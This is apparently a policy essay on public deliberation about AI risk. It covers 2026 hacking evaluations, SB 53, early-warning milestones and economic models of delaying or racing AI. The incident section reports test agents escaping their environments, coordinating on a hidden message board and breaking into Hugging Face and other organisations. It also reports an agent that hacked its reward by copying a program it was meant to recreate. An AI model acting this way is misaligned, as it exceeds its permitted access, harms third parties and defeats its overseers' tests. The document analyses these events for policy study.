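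Some of the sceptics who thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview had compared it with the wrong version. Some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. On harder tests, the later version was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

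It was harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use, so they were also searching much harder than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Experts had already checked curl, a data-transfer program, very thoroughly, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

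It therefore took specialists two months to confirm about half of what Anthropic had said. A newspaper reader in April could only decide whether to trust the company. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and this case supports that call. But even a perfect test of hacking skill would show only what a model can do when asked, not what people will ask for or what the model will do without being asked.

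### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In the summer of 2026, several companies were testing AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out long tasks on their own. The companies found that some of the agents had, without being asked, got out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers.

The first public report came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (Underhill, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, 20 July 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI said that the agent was its own (Reuters, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, 2026). The agent had escaped during a security test and broken into Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal.

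OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review the records of more than 141,000 of its own tests. On 30 July it said three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, had left them connected to the internet. The models got in through ordinary weaknesses such as poor passwords, and two of the three organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Meta made a similar admission that summer.

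OpenAI published much of the detail in a technical report on 26 August. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) explains that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board about three months earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using the board to move through the network, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

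An outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, carried it out with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. Newspapers in July had reported a single agent. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had worked together on the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

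About eight weeks passed between the first sign inside OpenAI and the company's public admission, and another five before outsiders learned the scale of the attack. People could still debate the conditions for releasing OpenAI's next model, Astra, because the company was holding it back while it reviewed its safety practices. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena, and the European Commission later made inquiries.

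The incidents are strong evidence for the old argument about reward hacking. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and received the reward for a correct answer. The incidents are weaker evidence about the agents that customers use, because the agents involved were taking hacking tests that required them to break into something. Anthropic found no sign of lasting harm from its own three cases. The number of similar cases at other developers is unknown, since Anthropic discovered its own only when it looked for them.

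### What developers have to disclose

A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders could hardly have debated that model beforehand, because only OpenAI knew what it could do.

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model, the tests it went through and the results. Epoch AI took many of its figures on hacking from these cards. But developers normally publish a system card only after they have decided to release the model, and they choose most of the tests themselves.

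California made some of this disclosure compulsory with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. As passed, the act mainly applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated number for GPT-4. These developers must publish their general approach to catastrophic risks, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

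Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI's agents and their message board met that description.

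California's public-records law does not apply to these incident reports, and the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. SB 53 can give officials an early warning, but a citizen who wants to debate a particular incident still depends mostly on the company, the victim or a journalist for information.

Outside evaluators can fill part of this gap if a company lets them examine unreleased models and internal records. They can then tell the public whether the company's account is right while leaving out details that would help attackers. How useful this is depends on how much they can see, how long they have, and who can remove material from their report. METR called its own investigation brief, and three people had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than the attack.

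### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

In all these cases the public had to react to whatever news came out. It could instead decide beforehand which news would matter. *Artificial Canaries*, a paper on the democratic governance of AI, proposes a method for choosing early-warning milestones, which it calls canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

In this method, a group of experts first names the abilities AI would need before it could have some major effect on society. They then draw a diagram together, with arrows from each ability to the others it would make possible. An ability with many arrows leading from it is a promising canary, because progress there brings several others closer. The paper tries the method on the harmful effects of language models and on progress towards high-level machine intelligence. It argues for doing this early because AI's effects may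 become too great to govern afterwards, and a warning would give the public time to influence what happens.

Suppose a parliament had promised in 2025 to hold hearings within a month of any AI model completing a simulated attack at least as long as AISI's "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview would have triggered the hearings in April 2026. They could have ended well before the July release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that also completed "The Last Ones", and about half a year before Moonshot published the weights of the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

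That plan would have worked only because AISI had access to Mythos Preview and published the result. If the developer had been the only one testing, it could have chosen when to warn the public. The milestone also has to come early. If it arrives together with the danger, the public gets no more time than the open-weight lag, about half a year. Todd admits that he used to misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A milestone set at 4% would give a longer warning than one at 50%, but it would also produce more false alarms.

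The experts' diagram may also be wrong. A panel that agreed with the researchers surveyed in December 2024 would have expected a famous maths problem to take about thirty more years to solve, and any canary that depended on it would have been useless. Finally, the parliament has to settle its response in advance, because otherwise passing a milestone will only lead to an argument about whether it mattered.

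### Which questions can have early answers

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, doubts that the most important warnings will be clear enough in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone at about 50%, and thinks the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to express that several basic disputes about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He concludes that people must act without the answers, and wants AI development to pause now.

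There is good reason to think he is right about some of these disputes. Whether people can keep control of a system much more capable than they are is hard to test without building one, and if they can't, the test itself could be disastrous. Experiments on weaker systems help, but someone has to judge whether the results will apply to more capable ones. The 50% figure is much weaker evidence. In an earlier forecasting tournament, which Saeri and colleagues mention, participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The wide gap between the two figures confirms that the disputes are unresolved, and gives the public little reason to adopt either number.

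Other risks are much easier to know in advance because they follow from how a company makes its money. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot hard to leave, and anyone can work this out from the business model before the product exists. The makers of leaded petrol had a similar reason to play down the danger of lead. According to Saeri and colleagues, the experts thought that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with them, so the people best placed to prevent the harm are not those who would suffer most from it.

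Incentives help predict what a company will tend to do, but not how far it will go or what accidents will happen. OpenAI, for example, gained nothing when its agents broke into its own systems. Irving's argument is mostly about what future systems will do, while the argument from incentives is mostly about what companies will do, so the two conflict less than they seem to. People who know nothing about how a model works internally can still usefully debate who should pay for the damage it causes, or whether a company should be the only judge of its own tests.

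The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection to early debate in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that many arguments introduce a remote possibility with an "if", then drop the "if" and treat the possibility as a problem that demands attention now. Someone might argue, for instance, that if AI ever runs whole companies without people, then parliament must decide today who owns the profits. Nordmann thought such reasoning wastes ethical concern, which is scarce, and draws it away from technologies that already exist.

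Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, society would be poorly prepared for serious problems that might arise later. The philosopher Armin Grunwald partly agreed with Nordmann in 2010. He accepted that speculation about distant technologies gives little guidance for action, but thought it useful for clarifying concepts and assumptions before people have to make decisions.

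Work on AI suggests a third reply. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) argue in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* that the point of anticipating harm is to be able to prevent it. If developers foresee a harm and stop it, their forecast turns out false, but they have done what they should. On this view, considering a possibility that never comes true can be worthwhile, as long as somebody makes good use of the result.

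These replies still leave out the "if", and Nordmann was right to ask for it. How much an "if" should worry people depends on the evidence for it, which can change quickly. At the start of 2026, he could fairly have criticized a worry about hundreds of AI agents secretly working together to break into another company. By the end of August, this had happened, and anyone running a test of that kind had to plan for it.

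## When acting early beats waiting for evidence

By September 2026, people could judge the danger of AI agents attacking other companies much better than in January. But if a capability spreads while people wait for evidence, their better judgement comes too late. Since the 1970s, economists have studied whether to act early or wait for evidence, first for forests and roads and more recently for AI.

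### Quasi-option value

Two papers introduced the central idea. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a wilderness if nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, preserving the land now leaves the option of building on it later, but building on it is irreversible.

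Suppose a road is worth 60, and the forest in its way is equally likely to be worth 20 or 90. The forest is worth 55 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the road. But a planner who expects to learn the forest's true value can wait, then build if it is 20 and keep the forest if it is 90. Waiting is worth 75 on average, 15 more than building now. The extra 15 is the quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn more before making it. Building today makes sense only if waiting loses more than 15. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

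Waiting for news has no value if the news could not change the decision. For example, if the forest were worth either 40 or 55, the planner would build the road in both cases.

Publishing an AI model's weights can't be undone. That is a reason to hold them back, provided that somebody uses the time to study the risk. Economists call the value of delaying an irreversible decision in order to learn more "quasi-option value".

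But restraint can be irreversible too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that a policy's costs may be as irrecoverable as the benefits it protects. If a government bans a line of AI research for ten years, the researchers will move to other fields and nobody will train their successors, so lifting the ban may not bring the knowledge back. If a ban delays a medicine, lifting it won't help the patients who have already died. In such cases the same reasoning favours permission, or at least exceptions that keep the research alive. A six-month delay to one release does much less permanent damage.

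According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument applies more widely than economists had recognised, but it can fail when people are very unwilling to give up consumption now for more of it later. In climate policy, the case for acting early also depends on whether people learn faster than the damage becomes permanent. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but that early action is worth more when learning is slow and the climate might tip quickly.

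### What waiting costs in a simple case

Suppose a new AI capability has a 0.2 chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous capability does 100 units of harm if people lose control of it. Restraint, such as limiting the capability to a few trusted organisations, prevents that harm but gives up 10 units of benefit. Waiting reveals whether the capability is dangerous, but there is a probability q that people will have lost control of it by then, perhaps because somebody has published an open-weight version.

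Waiting costs nothing if the capability is safe. If it is dangerous, late restraint still works with probability 1 − q and costs 10, and otherwise the harm costs 100. The average cost of waiting is therefore:

0.2 × [10(1 − q) + 100q] = 2 + 18q

Restraint now means a loss of 10 in every case, so waiting has a lower expected loss only if q is below 0.44. We can estimate q roughly from the measured lag between closed and open-weight models. If testers need a year to learn the truth and open-weight models catch up in half a year, q is close to 1.

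A short delay is a third choice. Suppose it causes a loss of 3 and halves q, because testers get more time before anyone publishes the model. The average loss is then 5 + 9q. At q = 0.5, the average loss is 11 for waiting, 10 for restraint and 9.5 for delay. Delay has the lowest average loss when q is between about 0.33 and 0.56. Waiting is best below that range, and restraining the capability at once is best above it.

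The best choice also depends on the chance of danger. With q still at 0.5, the costs are:

| Chance of danger | Waiting | Delay | Restraint now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.75 | 4.63 | 10 | Waiting |
| 0.10 | 5.50 | 6.25 | 10 | Waiting |
| 0.20 | 11.00 | 9.50 | 10 | Delay |
| 0.35 | 19.25 | 14.38 | 10 | Restraint |

These figures can also be used to estimate what a debate might be worth. Suppose 0.2 is a compromise between two camps that are equally likely to be right, one putting the chance at 0.05 and the other at 0.35. Without a debate, a government would choose delay, at a cost of 9.5. If a debate with expert witnesses could establish which camp was right, the government would wait if the chance was 0.05 and act if it was 0.35, at an average cost of about 6.4. The debate would be worth about 3.1, nearly a third of the cost of restraint.

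A debate that only moved the estimate to 0.19 or 0.21 would have no value by this measure, because delay would still be the best choice. People therefore don't need to agree on an exact probability. In this example, they need to judge whether it is below about 0.13, above about 0.22 or in between, before control is lost.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

The example has one decision, but an economy adopts AI gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. Here the switch is irreversible because the technology has become entrenched, rather than because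 it has been copied. They suggest that schools, for instance, may be unable to give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils learn less with them.

At first, nobody in the model knows whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. Society learns whether to expect a disaster at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. The damage from a disaster grows in proportion to the technology's power, since a language model that writes better can also produce better disinformation.

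A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of a disaster at that moment, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology and by the damage if it does. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

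Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which the new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would come after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years, by which time the chance of disaster has fallen to roughly 9%, and full adoption should take about 40 years. By comparison, ChatGPT passed a billion users in less than four years.

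If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth, surprisingly, is a reason to adopt more slowly here, because the potential damage grows faster too, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. This result holds only for large damage. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

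Private companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, starting with one of the most dangerous uses. For example, a social media company could profit from AI disinformation that was disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would have to know the likely damage in each one. A simpler rule would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

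The 40-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman started from a survey in which AI experts' median estimate of existential risk was about 10%, and doubled that estimate to allow for lesser harms. They also urge caution about their conclusions and acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

### Gans's case for learning through use

The economist Joshua Gans changed one assumption and got a very different result in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, people discover harm only by using AI. The model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. For example, if a tenth of the economy adopts it, the chance is one in ten.

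Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, has a 35% chance of being harmful, and does 3 of damage per period if it is. Someone who had no way to learn whether it is harmful would reject it, because the average damage of 1.05 exceeds the benefit. But if everyone adopts it in the first period, they lose 0.05 on average and find out whether it is harmful. They then keep it if it is safe (a 65% chance) and drop it otherwise, so their average gain over the two periods is 0.6, ignoring interest. Even a pessimist should therefore adopt AI quickly if it is easy to give up.

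If nobody can give AI up once they have adopted it, full adoption would lose 0.1 on average. Trying AI in a little under half the economy would still gain about 0.1, because the trial might reveal the harm before the rest followed. Gans also worked out what happens if researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, as time passes and without anyone using AI. He compared each case with one in which nobody could learn anything:

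| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI based on present evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay is in the bottom right of the table, and the clearest argument for speed is in the top left. The disagreement is older than AI. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", meaning information about the consequences of development arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

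People can learn about a technology's risks from tests or from use, and which one matters depends on the harm. Government testers learned how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could break into networks without anyone attacking a real one. For a harm like that, use adds danger but little knowledge, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is the better one. Gans accepts that laboratory learning works in areas such as medicines and building codes, where a product behaves much the same during tests and afterwards.

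Pausing to learn about a harm works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Gans describes a school where AI at first makes it harder to assess pupils and weakens their motivation, but later gives them new and more personal ways to learn. A short trial would reveal only the early harms. Similarly, a social media algorithm could look harmless in a test but change people's behaviour once millions used it. A general pause won't teach anyone much about harms that can only be studied with real users.

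In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage. A developer can run such an experiment with a closed model, but not by publishing the weights. The two theories therefore conflict less over a limited release of a closed model than over AI in general.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble with society's welfare. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. This caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. It is also the only such protection that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. If the company stays below the cap, society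 loses nothing on average, because the company slows down only when it has good reason to wait for news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where the limits should be, and who should set them, to democratic deliberation. In their June 2026 paper, they also judged the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature, since more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month. That attack shows how quickly a judgement based on the lack of harm can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that a pause in 2023 would have helped.

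The attack also exposes a weakness in the idea that every year without serious harm is evidence that AI is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman treat AI as one technology with one unknown danger. If AI is instead a series of capabilities, three years of using chatbots without serious harm give people little evidence about agents that can break into networks, and they have to start learning again.

### When rivals may not stop

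In all these models, one decision-maker can restrain the technology, but another developer may release the same capability anyway. Suppose that, in the earlier example with q at 0.5, there is a 10% chance that a rival defeats any restraint, whether early or late. Restraint now and waiting would both cost 12, and if the chance is higher, restraint now costs more than waiting. Delay costs 11 and remains the lowest-cost choice until the chance reaches 30%.

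In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Stopping removes any further risk, and the companies keep earning from what they have already built. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that the other will follow. If each finds out too slowly, or has too little trust that the other is rational, both may continue until disaster strikes.

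Better monitoring does not always help. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, so neither stops. This happens at intermediate levels of trust, and still faster detection solves the problem. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that much of the public debate about such a pause should be about how companies would check on one another.

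The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. If the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. A rule that binds every company could therefore be in the companies' own interest. But limiting their computing power could backfire when there are only a few companies, because it might leave them less to use for safety.

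Governments can get into the same position. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but fear even more that the other will get it first.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan asked how much safer a government could make AI without losing its lead over a rival. The paper considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and keep every advance within 12 months of its original date. Whether the regulator can do both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

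Li Gan took most of the scenario's main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The proposed alternative is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Because computing power keeps growing during that year, the developer then needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to match the original pace, and can use the rest for more safety research.

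This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Below 57%, no plan can keep both. These results follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and other forecasters put the risk much lower. Li Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. If that is right, a government that waits for obvious signs of danger will have very little time left.

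### Who bears the losses

Adding up costs and benefits doesn't show who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. In the first example, the 10 might be a software company's lost profits and the 100 pensioners' lost savings. Waiting could have the lower total cost and still be unfair to the pensioners, unless the company had to compensate them. If both groups took part in the debate, they might reject the option with the lower total cost.

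Delay also harms people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, only from the point of view of people now alive. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. On these assumptions, launching it at once would raise average remaining life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%.

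Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk if waiting can reduce it. In his fuller models, the best delay is often a few years or less, but it is longer if the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full use. Haggstrom calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure depends on enormous gains in lifespan that may never come, and on the assumption that a small chance of a very long life is a fair exchange for everyone's remaining years, an exchange many people would refuse. It also leaves out future generations.

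Extinction is also the hardest case for learning through use. In Gans's model, people respond in a second period to what they learned in the first, but some disasters would leave nobody to respond. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a large enough gain can offset a large loss. For harms like extinction, people have to learn from smaller accidents and laboratory tests, or act without knowing.

Lawsuits have a similar limit. Gans finds in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. But a court cannot compensate people who have died, or collect more from a company than the company owns.

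Some early measures are worth taking even if the danger never comes, because they cost little and keep later choices open. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' capacity to regulate AI now, whether one is hopeful or worried about the technology. Gans suggests another measure in his paper on learning. Somebody could one day use AI to forge historical documents that nobody could tell from real ones. A library could guard against this by storing digital copies of genuine documents with time stamps that nobody can alter, but it would have to start before convincing forgeries were in circulation.

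## Early warnings about AI and their side effects

A library will copy its documents before forgeries arrive only if someone warns it early. Scientists were warning about machines more intelligent than people about seventy years before ChatGPT. Their audiences were small for most of that time. Several people who took the warnings seriously went on to found AI companies.

### Who gave the warnings, and to whom

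Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave two talks on BBC radio in 1951. In one he called the danger that machines might surpass people "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Scholars disagree about how much he was joking.

Turing's first talk aired in May and again in July, according to *Can Digital Computers Think? (1951)*, on a station that *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* calls "highbrow". The second was for a discussion programme whose regular panellists, according to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, included two mathematicians who had worked with him during the war. Anyone with a radio could listen, but those who could answer him were mostly people like him. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later looked for others who had seen the issue in the 1950s and found "very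 few".

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener tried harder to reach people outside science. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, offering his technical and social ideas about automation (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He had already complained that union officials were "totally unprepared" for such large questions, in a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. Also in 1949, he wrote an article for The New York Times, *The Machine Age*. He rewrote it at an editor's request, but the newspaper never printed it. A scholar found it in an archive in 2012.

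Wiener's best-known warning began as a lecture to a scientific association in Chicago in December 1959. By then a computer could learn to beat its own programmer at draughts after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people might understand what such machines were doing only after the machines had done it, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Twenty years later, Collingridge described a similar problem for technology in general.

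I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing, wanted people to build ultraintelligent machines quickly. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he first presented his ideas at a conference in Los Angeles in 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in 1963. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good argued that it could design better machines, which could then design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

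Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he wrote in a short biography for an award ceremony that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Barrat, who got a copy of the biography from Good's assistant after Good's death, reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

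Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a more general audience with his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Ten years earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. He argued that some work, such as a judge's or a therapist's, should never be given to a computer, even one that could do it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review. Weizenbaum's concern did not depend on machines becoming superhuman, and it applies well to some uses of chatbots today.

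In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published a long essay in Wired (Joy, 2000). He thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in that people could copy the knowledge freely and needed no rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up some research altogether. The essay got "a lot of buzz", according to Karin (2000), and Joy repeated his concerns on CNN and at several forums of the Aspen Institute, a meeting place for American leaders. Joy considered public discussion of the dangers inadequate, which he attributed to the lack of profit in publicising them.

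Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could be impossible to correct once it was running, so its makers would have to work out how to control it first. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

People could hear or read all these warnings except Wiener's letter, his unprinted article and Good's 1998 biography. But the warnings hardly ever led to a useful debate, because nobody was about to make a decision that their audience could influence. No parliament in 1951 or 2000 was considering a law on intelligent machines. Bostrom's book differed because some of its readers had billions of dollars and could decide for themselves whether to start an AI laboratory.

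### Why safety researchers avoided publicity

By then a small research field had formed around these worries. Its oldest organisation was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to build superhuman AI. He later concluded that this was too dangerous without more research. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues summed up the institute's later work in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as "research, education, and conferences", without mentioning mass campaigning.

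Concern for their reputations was one reason safety researchers didn't campaign publicly. Bostrom had observed that serious academics avoid topics that attract cranks, in case people take them for cranks too. Safety researchers also needed AI researchers to listen to them, and a public campaign would have portrayed AI researchers as a menace. Many safety researchers expected advanced AI to be decades away and had no particular law to propose. They also feared that the issue would become partisan, or that politicians would hear only that AI was powerful and decide to get it first.

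These reasons were sensible in 2010, when people would probably have laughed at a newspaper campaign. They became weaker as AI improved, but habits changed slowly, and large numbers of researchers did not sign open letters about the danger until 2023.

### How a warning can help cause harm

One fear about early warnings is that they could make things worse. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, used the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. His definition excludes false alarms, though they can also do harm.

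Bostrom distinguished several ways in which information can help someone do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, is a data hazard because it may be all that an attacker lacks. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, because a skilled person can work out the details. For example, learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will build one. An attention hazard arises even when the facts are already public, because an attacker can learn from a warning which of the many ways to do harm are worth trying.

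Attention hazards have occurred in practice. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

In the hypothetical case of the voice-copying model, the weights would be a data hazard. The news that one minute of recording is enough to copy a voice would be an idea hazard, because rival developers would learn that it is possible. A newspaper article listing the banks that still accept a voice as proof of identity would mainly be an attention hazard, since any customer can already find that out by phoning.

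Bostrom thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it rather than keep quiet, because ignorance has dangers of its own. He also thought that clumsy censorship tends to backfire, and mentioned *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

After the war, Wiener wrote that he had to be careful about whom he told his scientific ideas, because he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people. Yet when he thought about automatic factories, he wondered whether his first duty might be to speak about material that could harm society (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). The two positions are compatible, because factory workers who need to know that automation is coming don't need the design of a gun-aiming device.

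### Talk of a race

A warning can also persuade people to hurry. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American bomb programme eventually followed. Hitler decided against a large programme in June 1942, but the Americans did not know this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the American project, which also gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. Einstein and Szilard later regretted their part. Their fear was reasonable given what they knew, and Bostrom says the same of the scientists who joined the project. But most of those scientists kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered and the reason for the warning was gone.

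Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this concern to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. People who believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and see cooperation as naive, even if nobody else is racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rivals are more likely to stop when each trusts the other to be rational, and talk of a race erodes that trust.

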